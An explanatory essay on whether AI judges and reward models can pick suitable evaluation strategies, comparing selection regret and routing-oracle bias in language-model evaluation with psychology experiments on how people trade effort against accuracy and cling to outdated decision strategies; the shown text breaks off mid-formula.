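# Can an AI judge be trusted to choose its own evaluation strategy?

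## What an AI judge chooses, and how to tell whether it chose well

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Companies and researchers use them because human raters are slow and expensive, and because most of what a chatbot writes has no answer key. Many public rankings of models depend on AI judges. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, for instance, a judge compares each model's answers to 500 user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) points out that developers justify many new models and training methods partly by such scores.

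A reward model is a judge whose scores developers use to train another model, usually by reinforcement learning. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model that wrote them to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Some reward models output only a number. Their builders take a language model, replace the layer that turns its internal state into words with one that computes a single score, and train it to widen the gap between its scores for the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected. A generative reward model can still write, and it produces a written evaluation followed by a verdict, meaning its final score or preference. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, call the number-only design direct and often effective but opaque, and they also find the reasoning of many earlier generative models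 superficial. The important difference for the question of choice is that a number-only model runs the same short computation on every item, while a generative model must write something before its verdict, and that text can vary from item to item. The procedure a generative model follows to reach its verdict is its evaluation strategy, or mode.

### Why a judge's errors spread

When a judge's scores are used to train another model, its errors change how that model behaves, not just where it ranks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case of a biased training signal. OpenAI was training its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select, and the reward signal for it happened to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The bias showed up in 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit. Although OpenAI applied the reward only in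 the Nerdy condition, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, and many examples turned up in the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not say what kind of system produced the signal, but an AI judge's bias could spread the same way.

Not every error does damage, though. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out which answers gain probability in a simplified version of this training. In the simplest case, the push on an answer equals its current probability multiplied by its reward minus the current average reward. So a wrong score hardly matters if the model almost never writes that answer. A score that is too low can even help if it keeps the model from getting stuck on a mediocre answer it writes often. The worrying errors are high scores for bad answers that the model already tends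 to produce. A judge with an unsuitable strategy for a whole class of items could plausibly make many of these errors, because it would repeatedly overrate the same sort of bad answer.

### What there is to choose, and who chooses

A judge can vary how much it reasons. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), Guo, Chi and colleagues trained judges to write out a chain of reasoning before each verdict. They counted the tokens (word fragments) in each chain, a rough counterpart of the mental steps that psychologists count as effort. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the chains averaged 848 tokens for reasoning items, 422 for chat and 320 for safety. "Chat Hard" items averaged only 364, fewer than ordinary chat, although the judges made far more mistakes on them. Length seems to have depended more on an item's subject than on its difficulty.

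A judge can also vary its procedure. It might solve the problem itself and check both answers against its solution, or compare the answers point by point without solving the problem. The procedure is separate from the amount of reasoning, since a judge can write 800 tokens about the tone of two proofs without checking a line of either.

Two AI judges can reach the same verdict using different criteria. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the answer that human experts preferred. The o3 model identified that the other answer broke the limit and never named the product, while o3-mini listed the winner's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths without checking the length. The o3 model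 matched three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini matched none, a difference that the verdicts alone would not show.

Systems also differ in whether the judge states its choice. In RM-R1, the output begins with a label, Chat or Reasoning, followed by either a rubric (a written list of criteria, here with weights) or the judge's own solution. In Mix-GRM, the system introduced in *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the choice is implicit in the style of the text. Guo and colleagues' judges don't label their choice either, but their reasoning runs longer on some items.

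In other systems, a separate component called a router makes the choice. RACER, the router in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), switches a reasoning judge on or off under a fixed budget. When a reward model's score is uncertain, the router in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the item to an LLM judge, which takes more compute to run.

Some of these arrangements are easier to check than others. Anyone can count declared labels and compare them with the items, but the text after a label may not follow the procedure it names. When the choice is implicit, someone first has to judge which strategy a piece of text represents. A router's decisions are easy to log, but the router has to make them before the expensive judge writes anything.

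### Selection regret

Selection regret is the accuracy a judge loses by not choosing the best available strategy for a given kind of item. Research on algorithm selection, where a program picks which solver to run on a problem, has a similar measure. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* uses a "misclassification penalty", the difference in performance between the algorithm that ran and the best one for the same problem.

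Suppose 70% of the items a judge evaluates are chat and 30% are mathematics, and the judge can either answer quickly or solve the problem first.

| Policy | Chat (70%) | Mathematics (30%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always judge quickly | 80% | 60% | 74.0% |
| Always solve first | 74% | 85% | 77.3% |
| Better mode for each type | 80% | 85% | 81.5% |
| Worse mode for each type | 74% | 60% | 69.8% |

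Always solving first has a regret of 4.2 points, all from chat, and always judging quickly has a regret of 7.5 points, all from mathematics. If the judge chooses for itself and picks the better mode with probability *q* on both types, its accuracy is 69.8% + 11.7*q* points. To beat always solving first, *q* has to exceed about 64%. A judge that tosses a coin between modes gets 75.7%, which is lower than it would get by always solving first.

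Real selectors are unlikely to be equally good on both types, and the share of correct choices is then misleading, because choosing the wrong mode lowers accuracy by 25 points on a mathematics item but only 6 on a chat item. A selector that picks the better mode on 90% of chat items and 50% of mathematics items chooses correctly 78% of the time, yet its accuracy is 77.3%, practically no better than always solving first. If the two figures are swapped, it chooses correctly only 62% of the time, but its accuracy rises to about 78.7%.

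The numbers in that example are made up, but real results show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues also trained a judge of the same size on the same data to give its verdict directly, with no reasoning. On RewardBench, the direct 32-billion-parameter judge beat the reasoning one on chat (96.1% against 94.7%) and hard chat (85.1% against 81.1%). The reasoning judge won narrowly on safety (90.7% against 89.5%) and by a lot on reasoning (98.3% against 90.9%). Averaged over the four categories, reasoning every time scores 91.2%, and using the better judge for each category would score about 92.6%. Perfect selection by category would therefore add less than 1.5 points, and a selector equally reliable in all four would need to choose correctly more than 61% of the time to beat reasoning every time. The comparison is only a rough guide, because these are two separately trained models rather than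 two modes of one judge.

Selecting a strategy for each item can save money on reasoning even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In the invented example, a selector that is only as accurate as always solving first skips the solving on more than half of the items.

### Why hindsight overstates what a selector could do

The 81.5% in the table comes from success rates that the example assumes. In practice, nobody knows these rates. Running both modes once on every item, and counting the item as winnable if either verdict was right, overestimates the score of a perfect selector.

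If a judge is right 80% of the time and has a second "mode" that tosses a coin, the coin will be right on half of the questions the judge gets wrong. The hindsight score, which counts a question as correct if either mode is right, is therefore 90%. No selector could reach that score, because the coin carries no information and the best policy is to ignore it. This inflation is especially bad for judges that compare two answers, because whenever two modes disagree one of them must be right, whereas two solvers of an open-ended mathematics problem can disagree and both be wrong.

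Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works out the algebra for routers that choose between models, and the same algebra applies to choosing between modes. Suppose two modes are right on some item with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. A selector that commits before seeing a verdict is right with probability at most the larger of the two. Choosing in hindsight succeeds whenever either mode is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) if the modes err independently. With the invented figures, that is 94.8% on chat and 94.0% on mathematics, or about 94.6% overall. If all items of a type are alike, 13 points of that overall figure are due to luck.

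Real items of the same type differ. Some chat questions depend on a fact that the judge would catch by solving the question first, and a selector that could spot those questions would genuinely beat 81.5%. The true ceiling is the average, over items, of the better mode's chance of success on each one. We can't determine it from a single run per mode because the estimated ceiling then equals the hindsight score, as Chen shows.

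Setting a judge's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not stop its verdicts from flipping between runs. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on identical comparisons at temperature zero. Verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard, and about 40% of the time on the items where the verdict varied at all. At temperature 1, the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had an average flip rate of about 14%.

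*Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reports the same bias in competitions between programs that solve logic problems. Its clearest example is a set of identical copies of one randomised solver. The set's "virtual best", which takes the fastest copy's time on each problem, gets faster with every copy added, although there is no benefit in choosing among identical copies. On one set of real competition problems, the usual method overstated the gap between the single best solver and perfect selection by about 15%.

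Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, found this bias in language models too. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, and hindsight selection inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. In their simplest case, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With only one answer per model, the hindsight score can be close to meaningless. For one pair of models in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), it ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending only on which answer the benchmark kept. That range is wider than the estimated gain from choosing well between the two models, which was 0.58 points.

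The large gaps that routing studies report may overstate how much routers could improve. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that 21 routing methods cluster around a similar accuracy, far below an oracle that always picks a model that succeeds. It attributes the gap to routers having to predict success before any model has answered, which is hard on individual difficult questions. That probably explains much of the gap, but some of it may also come from chance successes that no router could predict.

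### Verdict-only reward

Luck also affects how a judge learns to choose. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the mainstream way to train a generative reward model is reinforcement learning on whether its verdict matches the correct label. In RM-R1, the reward depends only on this match, with +1 for a match and −1 for a miss. Training then makes all the text that led to a rewarded verdict more likely, including the choice of mode and any bad reasons. With only two possible verdicts, a blind guess is right half the time, and Wang, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of correct verdicts. A verdict-only reward can still teach a judge to select the better mode, because that mode wins more often, but the training signal is sometimes weak. In the invented example, the average reward on chat is 0.60 for quick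 judging and 0.48 for solving first, a gap of 0.12. On mathematics the averages are 0.20 and 0.70, a gap of 0.50, so the pressure to choose correctly is about four times as strong as on chat.

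## How people trade effort against accuracy: the experiments of Payne, Bettman and Johnson

Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, proposed that people want the strategy that takes the least investment for a satisfactory solution. Which strategy that is depends on the problem, the surroundings and the person. *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*, a report that Beach co-wrote, gives their definition of a strategy: the procedures someone uses to compare courses of action, plus the rule that turns the results into a choice. It covers everything from formal decision analysis to habit. A follow-up article, *Problem solving strategies* (1978), describes the selection as a cost-benefit analysis in which people choose the strategy they think has the greatest expected net gain.

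This idea is hard to test because it can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. If someone uses a crude method, one can always say that a better one would have taken too much effort. Testing it requires measures of effort and accuracy that don't depend on what the person did.

### Counting mental steps

Johnson and Payne (1984) proposed such measures in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, a report that became a journal article in 1985. They broke strategies into small mental operations called elementary information processes, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying, and eliminating an option. A strategy's effort on a given problem is the number of operations it takes. Johnson and Payne wrote each strategy as a set of if-then rules so that a computer could make the choice and count the operations.

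Four strategies matter most here. Suppose an employer is choosing between job candidates rated on several attributes, each with an importance weight.

- Weighted additive: multiply each rating by its weight, add up the products and pick the highest total.
- Equal weights: add up the ratings and ignore the weights.
- Lexicographic: pick the candidate with the highest rating on the most important attribute, and look at the next attribute only to break a tie.
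- Elimination by aspects: drop every candidate who falls below a minimum on the most important attribute, then do the same with the next attribute, until one candidate remains.

Weighted additive and equal weights are compensatory strategies, because a high rating on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another. The lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects are noncompensatory, because one attribute can decide the choice regardless of the others.

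Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, use a small problem to show how the counting works. The last column adds the weighted totals.

| Candidate | Leadership (weight 6) | Creativity (weight 4) | Experience (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

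Under the weighted additive strategy, C wins after 47 steps: 24 reads (a weight and a rating for each of the 12 cells), 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons of totals. An employer using the lexicographic rule reads the three weights and makes two comparisons to find that leadership matters most, then reads four leadership ratings and makes three more comparisons. C wins again, after 12 steps, or 15 if discarding each losing candidate counts as a step. Equal weights takes 23 steps and ends in a tie between A and C.

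Shortcuts can also lead to worse choices. In another of Bettman and colleagues' examples, with three candidates and four attributes, elimination by aspects takes 36 steps and selects a candidate whose weighted total is 93. It rejects a candidate with a total of 112 in the last round for scoring 6 on leadership, where the minimum is 7. The full calculation would have taken 47 steps, so the employer saves 11 steps but hires the wrong person, at least by the employer's own weights.

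Bettman and colleagues tested whether a count of steps measures effort by training seven adults to use six strategies and giving them 20 problems for each. The computer showed only the values that the prescribed strategy required next, so the researchers knew which steps each person had to take. A model that gave each kind of step its own weight, with adjustments for the person and for practice, explained 84% of the variation in decision times and 59% of the variation in reported effort. A multiplication took about 2.2 seconds and an addition about 0.8. A model that counted only the reading steps did nearly as well, at 75% and 56%. Letting the weights in the first model differ between people improved its fit to 90% and 80%, so the same strategy is probably harder work for some people than for others.

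### The simulations

In Johnson and Payne's first simulation, a program chose between gambles using six rules, in 36 conditions with 200 problems each. An earlier simulation by the psychologist Warren Thorngate had suggested that people could often ignore probabilities and still choose well. Johnson and Payne got the same result when they generated gambles by Thorngate's method, which makes the probabilities of the outcomes fairly similar. Ignoring probabilities then achieved about 87% of the possible improvement over random choice. When they made the probabilities more unequal, that figure fell to about two-thirds, while a rule that considered only each gamble's most likely outcome rose from about 74% to roughly 90%. Thorngate's conclusion depended on how the gambles were generated, and the same worry applies to any evaluation strategy that looks good on a single benchmark.

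In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), published as an article in 1988, Payne, Bettman and Johnson ran a much larger simulation of ten strategies. These were the four above, random choice and five others. Satisficing takes the first option that meets a minimum on every attribute. The majority rule compares options in pairs and keeps the one that wins on more attributes. A looser lexicographic rule treats near-ties as ties. The last two are hybrids that start with elimination by aspects until three or fewer options remain, after which one uses weighted addition and the other uses the majority rule.

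The problems had 2, 5 or 8 options and 2, 5 or 8 attributes. The weights were either fairly similar or very unequal. Some sets could contain dominated options, which are worse than another option on every attribute, and other sets excluded them. The program had either no time limit or a limit of 150, 100 or 50 steps. With two settings for the minimum ratings, this made 288 conditions. Each strategy faced 200 random problems in each condition.

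The accuracy score is the chosen option's weighted total minus the total expected from a random choice, divided by the best total minus that same expected total. In the job example, a random choice has an expected total of 58 and the best option has a total of 66. Picking C scores 1, D scores 0.5, A scores 0.25, and B scores well below zero. The weighted additive strategy gets a perfect score by definition if it has time to finish. The simulation can therefore show how close a shortcut comes to weighing everything, but not whether weighing everything gives the right answer.

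Each cell in the table below shows accuracy with no time limit, then accuracy with a limit of 50 steps. The step counts are averages with no time limit.

| Strategy | Steps | Dominated options possible, similar weights | Dominated options possible, unequal weights | No dominated options, similar weights | No dominated options, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.24 |
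| Equal weights | 85 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.18 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.90 / 0.59 | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| Lexicographic with near-ties | 79 | 0.71 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.77 / 0.51 |
| Elimination by aspects | 85 | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Majority rule | 144 | 0.62 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.17 | 0.07 / −0.02 | 0.09 / 0.02 |
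| Satisficing | 55 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | 104 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| Elimination, then majority rule | 88 | 0.69 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.36 |

Payne and colleagues first found that no shortcut did well in every setting. The equal-weights rule scored 0.89 when the weights were similar and dominated options were possible, since ignoring the weights then loses little. It scored 0.27 when the weights were unequal and there were no dominated options. The lexicographic rule was best when one attribute mattered much more than the rest.

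Always using the lexicographic rule, the best single shortcut, gives an average accuracy of 0.79 over the four columns. A perfect selector would switch to equal weights for the first column, raising the average to 0.84. This is moderately less accurate than the full calculation but takes about 66 steps per choice instead of 160. In this set of environments, the selection regret would be quite small, about five points, for someone who stuck to the lexicographic rule, but much larger for someone who stuck to equal weights.

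The other main finding was that the full calculation, the weighted additive strategy, did poorly when time was short. With a 50-step limit, it averaged 0.23, against 0.56 for elimination by aspects and 0.54 for the lexicographic rule. In every column, at least five of the eight shortcuts beat it. The weighted additive strategy finishes one option before starting the next, and with eight options and eight attributes it needs about 400 steps. Fifty steps cover roughly one option, and the program then had to choose that option because it had no other total to compare. Strategies that begin with a quick look at every option lose less accuracy when time runs out.

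The simulation probably understates how long the full calculation takes compared with other strategies, because every simulated step takes the same time. Multiplications were the slowest steps in Bettman and colleagues' measurements, and only strategies that use the weights as multipliers need them.

### Watching people choose

Payne and colleagues tested whether people switch strategies in the way that did best in the simulation. Sixteen Duke University undergraduates each made 40 choices from sets of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, with payoffs from one cent to $9.99, and all the gambles in a set had the same four probabilities. These probabilities were similar in half of the sets and very unequal in the other half. Each set came up twice, once with no time limit and once with a limit of 15 seconds. Students in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds on average. At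 the end, the experimenters played one of each student's chosen gambles for real money.

A program called Mouselab recorded how the students searched. It hid each payoff and probability in a box that opened only while the cursor was inside it. The program logged the order and duration of each look. From these logs, Payne and colleagues computed an index that runs from +1 for a person who always moves between values of the same gamble to −1 for a person who always compares different gambles on the same outcome. Equal weighting should raise the index, and lexicographic choice should lower it.

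The index fell from −0.12 with similar probabilities to −0.37 with unequal ones, as the simulation results would suggest, and the share of time that students spent on the most likely outcome rose from 34% to 44%. These shifts are the study's best evidence that people care about accuracy when they choose a strategy, because unequal probabilities change which shortcut is accurate but hardly change how many steps each shortcut takes. A student who only wanted to save effort would have used the same low-effort rule on both kinds of set.

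The time limit affected strategy less. Under it, students opened about 17 boxes instead of 36 and spent 0.49 seconds on each look instead of 0.67, but the search index moved only from −0.22 to −0.28, just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds instead of 15. They sped up and perhaps concentrated a little more on the most likely outcome, but the limit did not change their search index, though unequal probabilities still did. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first work faster, then leave things out, and change strategy only if that isn't enough. That order is plausible, but they inferred it from comparing two small groups.

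So the students mostly shifted in the right direction, but not all the way, and their choices were much less accurate than those of simple rules in the simulation. Without a time limit, the students' accuracy averaged 0.62, while the equal-weights and lexicographic rules scored about 0.9 in the environments that suited them. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the simulated problems came in other sizes and the score treats a student's dislike of risk as an error. But it does suggest that the students had trouble carrying out a strategy consistently as well as choosing a sensible one.

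Payne and colleagues also checked whether students chose more accurately when they searched in the recommended way. In the second half of the first experiment, students who searched gamble by gamble generally chose more accurately. The relationship reversed only for sets with unequal probabilities and a 15-second limit, where searching by outcome did better in the simulation. That reversal is the most impressive match between the simulation and behaviour, but the correlation was only −0.20 and not quite significant (p = 0.08).

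With practice, the students' accuracy under the 15-second limit rose from 0.33 in the first 20 choices to 0.63 in the last 20, which was as good as without a limit. But there was no reliable change in the search index between the two halves, so the order in which the students opened the boxes does little to explain what they learned.

### When adaptivity fails

*The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), the book in which Payne, Bettman and Johnson brought this work together, assumes that people have a set of strategies to choose from. The chapter *Deciding how to decide* (1993) treats the use of several strategies as a sensible response by a limited mind with several goals. A later chapter, *When may adaptivity fail?* (1993), gives two broad reasons why people may not adapt even when they are trying to. First, they may lack the knowledge they need. They may misread the problem, not know a suitable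 strategy, misjudge how accurate or laborious a strategy will be, or not know how much accuracy they are willing to give up. Second, they may know which strategy to use but be unable to carry it out because of stress or the limits of memory and calculation. People can also keep a routine that used to work after conditions have changed.

Later experiments found a failure of the first sort. In *When time is money* (1996), delay reduced what participants could earn, so a quick decision was often worth more than a careful one. Participants generally adapted to this, but they handled it badly when an instruction to emphasise accuracy conflicted with the payoff for speed. They had a lower expected payoff under that instruction than when they were told to save effort.

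Johnson and Payne point out that if people had to decide how to decide, they would also have to decide how to make that decision, and so on without end. They think it more likely that people gradually learn which strategies suit which problems. Learning this from outcomes is hard in risky choice, because outcomes often arrive late, a good gamble can lose, and people see only what happened to the option they took. Johnson and Payne suggest that people learn instead by watching their own reasoning. Someone might notice that one outcome is much more likely than the others, try ignoring the rest, and check that the shortcut doesn't pick obviously inferior options. The students in the Mouselab experiments improved even though they saw no gamble played until the end, which fits this idea.

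### What carries over to an AI judge

A judge trained with a verdict-only reward learns only from outcomes. It has some advantages over a gambler, because every training item has a label and training can sample many evaluations of the same item. But the reward doesn't include the kind of check on reasoning that Johnson and Payne describe.

The two reasons for failure apply fairly directly to an AI judge. A judge might mistake a mathematics question for casual chat, which is a failure of selection, or it might rightly decide to solve the problem first and then get the solution wrong. Both produce a wrong verdict, but better selection would help only with the first. Spotting the type of item is also harder for a judge than it was for the students, who could see on the screen that one probability was 0.86 and the others were tiny. No one shows a judge the correct weights for an essay's accuracy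 and style. Payne and colleagues expected people to adapt better to features that they notice easily.

The analogy is weakest on effort. A judge's token count resembles a count of mental steps, and Bettman and colleagues' success with reads alone suggests that even a crude count can be useful. A hard cap on tokens could also cause the same failure as the 50-step limit if a judge examines one answer at such length that it has to give its verdict before reaching the other. But people feel effort and lose time, whereas a language model has no comparable incentive to save tokens unless its training or a budget creates one. RM-R1 gives a correct verdict the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50. A judge trained this way isn't trading effort against accuracy, so something other than the trade-off Beach and Mitchell described must determine how long it reasons.

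Developers can create that trade-off by penalizing reasoning, and the size of the penalty then matters a great deal. Suppose they subtract 0.1 from the reward whenever the judge solves a problem before giving its verdict. On the invented mathematics items from earlier, solving first raises the average reward by 0.50, far more than the penalty. On another type of item, solving first might raise accuracy only from 80% to 84%. The average reward then rises from 0.60 to 0.68, which is less than the penalty, so training will push the judge to answer without solving the problem first. This lowers its accuracy on those items by four percentage points. By the definition used here, that loss is selection regret, even though the judge has made the trade-off its developers set up.

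## When people keep a strategy that no longer works: the stock market experiments

The students Payne and colleagues tested could see on the screen when one outcome was much more likely than the others. In many tasks, people can't see which strategy will do best and have to learn it from the results of their choices. Psychologists have studied this with a game in which participants buy information about companies and then pick one to invest in. Bröder and Newell (2008) review their two laboratories' experiments with this game in *Challenging some common beliefs*. Most participants found a suitable strategy when the game was new to them, but many kept it after it had stopped working well.

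### Buying information about companies

In a typical version, each company has four yes-or-no cues, such as whether its turnover has grown in recent months. The cues start hidden, and participants pay a small sum to uncover each one. They can buy as many as they like before they choose a company and see what they earned. Some experiments ran for 160 or 180 rounds.

Researchers compare the participants' choices with two strategies, take-the-best and weighted adding. Someone using take-the-best, a lexicographic rule, starts with the most valid cue. A cue's validity is how often it points to the better company when the companies differ on it. If the companies differ on the most valid cue, the participant picks the one with the favourable value and ignores all other cues. If they don't, the participant checks the next most valid cue, and so on. Weighted adding, the weighted additive strategy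 from Payne and colleagues' simulation, here means picking the company with the highest weighted total of cues.

Suppose the four cues have validities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Company A looks good only on the first cue, and company B looks good on the other three. Take-the-best picks A after buying two cue values, one for each company. Weighted adding uses the validities as weights, which gives A 0.80 and B 1.95, so it picks B after buying all eight cue values. Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski (2013), in *The environment matters*, note that weighted adding can take fewer purchases, because a person can stop once the hidden cues could no longer change the result.

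Which strategy earns more depends on how the experimenters set the payoffs. Extra cues improve choices enough to cover their price in a compensatory environment, but not in a noncompensatory one, where take-the-best earns more.

### Finding the strategy that pays

In early experiments, people bought less information when it cost more, and in one of them about 65% of participants made choices that fitted take-the-best. Bröder and Newell see two problems with treating this as evidence of good strategy selection. High prices may have discouraged people from buying information whether or not it was worth the money. The experiment with the 65% figure also required participants to buy cues in order of validity, which made take-the-best the natural strategy.

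Bröder and his colleagues therefore kept the price of a cue constant and varied the payoffs, so that take-the-best earned more than weighted adding in some conditions and less in others. Across 11 conditions in which the game was new to the participants, the share of take-the-best users rose with its relative payoff (a correlation of 0.83). Some of the payoff differences were quite small, so participants must have been fairly sensitive to them. But the correlation is based on group percentages, and in every condition a substantial share of people used the wrong strategy. Bröder and Newell tried 15 personality measures, and none predicted who would use which strategy.

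People also seem to prefer having all the information at first. Bröder and Newell suspect that having all of it feels safer, and that participants have to learn they can ignore some of it. Kämmer and colleagues found the same tendency in a similar game about drilling for oil, which 240 people played alone or in pairs. Participants did better from the start when weighted adding was the right strategy. When take-the-best was right, they had to unlearn their default, and pairs did this faster than individuals.

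In an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), 38% of participants kept buying a cue that had no predictive value. This is hard to explain as a trade-off between effort and accuracy, because buying the cue took money and effort without improving accuracy.

### After the payoffs change

Bröder and Schiffer (2006) tested what happens when a good strategy stops working. Their participants chose among three companies, each described by four cues. Each cue value they bought reduced their gain from that round by 4%, so buying all 12 reduced it by 48%. The game had two phases of 80 rounds. For half of the participants, the environment switched from compensatory to noncompensatory, or the reverse, between the phases, and half of that group got a hint that something had changed.

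According to Bröder and Schiffer's analysis, most people in the switched groups kept the strategy they had settled on in the first phase. The hint helped only slightly, and even moving participants to a similar but different task made little difference.

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated a similar effect in the 1940s with water-measuring puzzles. His participants practised on problems solvable by filling the largest jar, then pouring out enough to fill a second jar once and the smallest jar twice. Later they had to measure 20 units with jars holding 23, 49 and 3. Many used the practised method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) and missed the much easier 23 − 3. Luchins called this an Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Other psychologists had shown that people keep choosing a familiar option, and Bröder and Schiffer found that they also keep using a familiar method to choose.

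Rieskamp (2008) reanalysed the data in *The importance of learning when making inferences* and found more mixed results. The table shows the percentage of participants he classified as using the better strategy in each phase. He doesn't report first-phase figures separately for the groups that later switched, so the first column of percentages combines those groups with the ones that didn't switch.

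| Environment, first phase → second phase | Better strategy used, rounds 1–80 | Better strategy used, rounds 81–160 |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompensatory → noncompensatory | 79% | 77% |
| Compensatory → compensatory | 58% | 70% |
| Noncompensatory → compensatory | 79% | 27% |
| Compensatory → noncompensatory | 58% | 65% |

People who had learned take-the-best were very slow to give it up. But most of those who started in the compensatory environment eventually switched to take-the-best once it paid more. Bröder and Schiffer had instead reported that people clung to compensatory strategies even more than to take-the-best.

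The two analyses probably disagree because Bröder and Schiffer allowed for several compensatory strategies, so more participants' choices fitted one of them, while Rieskamp used only one. Rieskamp's evidence for a switch to take-the-best also isn't very strong, since each strategy predicted only about 40–55% of the choices in that group. The data suggest that people change slowly, at least in one direction, but they aren't enough to conclude firmly which strategy is harder to abandon. Nobody can observe these strategies directly, so the classification may depend on which ones the researchers put on the list, as it may with an AI judge's implicit strategies.

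### Why choosing may cost more than carrying out

Beach and Mitchell, and later Payne and colleagues, assumed that compensatory strategies take more mental effort. If that effort stops people from using them, a distraction should make people more likely to use take-the-best. Bröder and Schiffer tested this in a 2003 study. Half of the participants had to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits while they played the stock market game. Take-the-best had a slightly higher payoff.

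Without the distraction, 60% of participants used take-the-best. With it, only 26% did, and most of the others used a compensatory strategy. The distraction moved people towards the strategy that was supposed to be harder. Participants could evidently still combine several cues while counting nines, but fewer worked out that this was unnecessary.

Results on intelligence are consistent with this. In a study by Bröder and Eichler, take-the-best users scored slightly higher on an intelligence test than people who used compensatory strategies. The researchers had expected the opposite, but when they checked the payoffs, they found that take-the-best had an advantage of about 10% in their game. Two later experiments repeated the result in environments that favoured take-the-best.

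Bröder and Newell conclude that the demanding part of a moderately complex new task is choosing a strategy. Once people have one, they can apply it as a routine that takes little attention. Decision times in the 2006 experiment fit this idea. They fell after the first 10 to 20 rounds and did not rise again when the payoffs changed, even after the hint, so participants seem not to have stopped to reconsider their strategy.

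The distraction result may have another explanation. People tend to start with weighted adding and need feedback to move away from it, so counting nines may have slowed that learning and left more of them using weighted adding. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it used only an environment that favoured take-the-best. In a compensatory environment, the distracted participants might have looked well adapted. Under either explanation, the problem is in choosing a strategy, since distracted people could still carry out weighted adding.

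Bröder and Newell also limit their conclusion to tasks like theirs, with at most three options and six cues, nearly all of them yes-or-no. They report a clear counterexample from another study by Bröder and Schiffer. Participants first memorised details about suspects in a fictional crime, such as their clothes. They then learned what witnesses had reported, which made some details more important than others. When they judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty, they had to recall every cue from memory. A distracting task increased their use of take-the-best, as the effort account predicts.

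The likely reason is that recalling a fact takes effort, while reading one off a screen takes almost none. Bröder and Gaissmaier's reanalysis of decision times supports this. People whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer to decide the more cues they would have had to recall before finding one that separated the suspects. People also used take-the-best less when they had memorised pictures rather than words, presumably because pictures bring back several details at once. When the cues were on a screen, it made no difference whether they were pictures or words.

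So carrying out a strategy can take a lot of effort if people have to retrieve or produce information that isn't in front of them. Some of an AI judge's strategies also require this. Comparing the tone of two answers uses text the judge already has, but solving the problem before judging the answers means producing a solution that may not be in either answer. For a judge with such strategies, choosing a strategy and carrying it out are both difficult enough to matter.

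### Learning from rewards

None of these experiments says how people learn which strategy to use. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a theory based on reinforcement, called strategy selection learning. Each strategy *i* has an expectancy *q*(*i*), a running total of how well it has done. The chance of selecting it in round *t* is its share of all the expectancies:

*p*ₜ(*i*) = *q*ₜ(*i*) / Σⱼ *q*ₜ(*j*)

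After each round, the payoff *r* goes to the strategy that the person used, and the others stay the same:

*q*ₜ(*i*) = *q*ₜ₋₁(*i*) + *I*ₜ₋₁(*i*) · *r*ₜ₋₁(*i*)

*I* is 1 for the strategy used and 0 for the rest. If two strategies would have picked the same company, the model divides the credit according to how likely each was. The starting values are

*q*₁(*i*) = *r*_correct · *w* · *β*ᵢ

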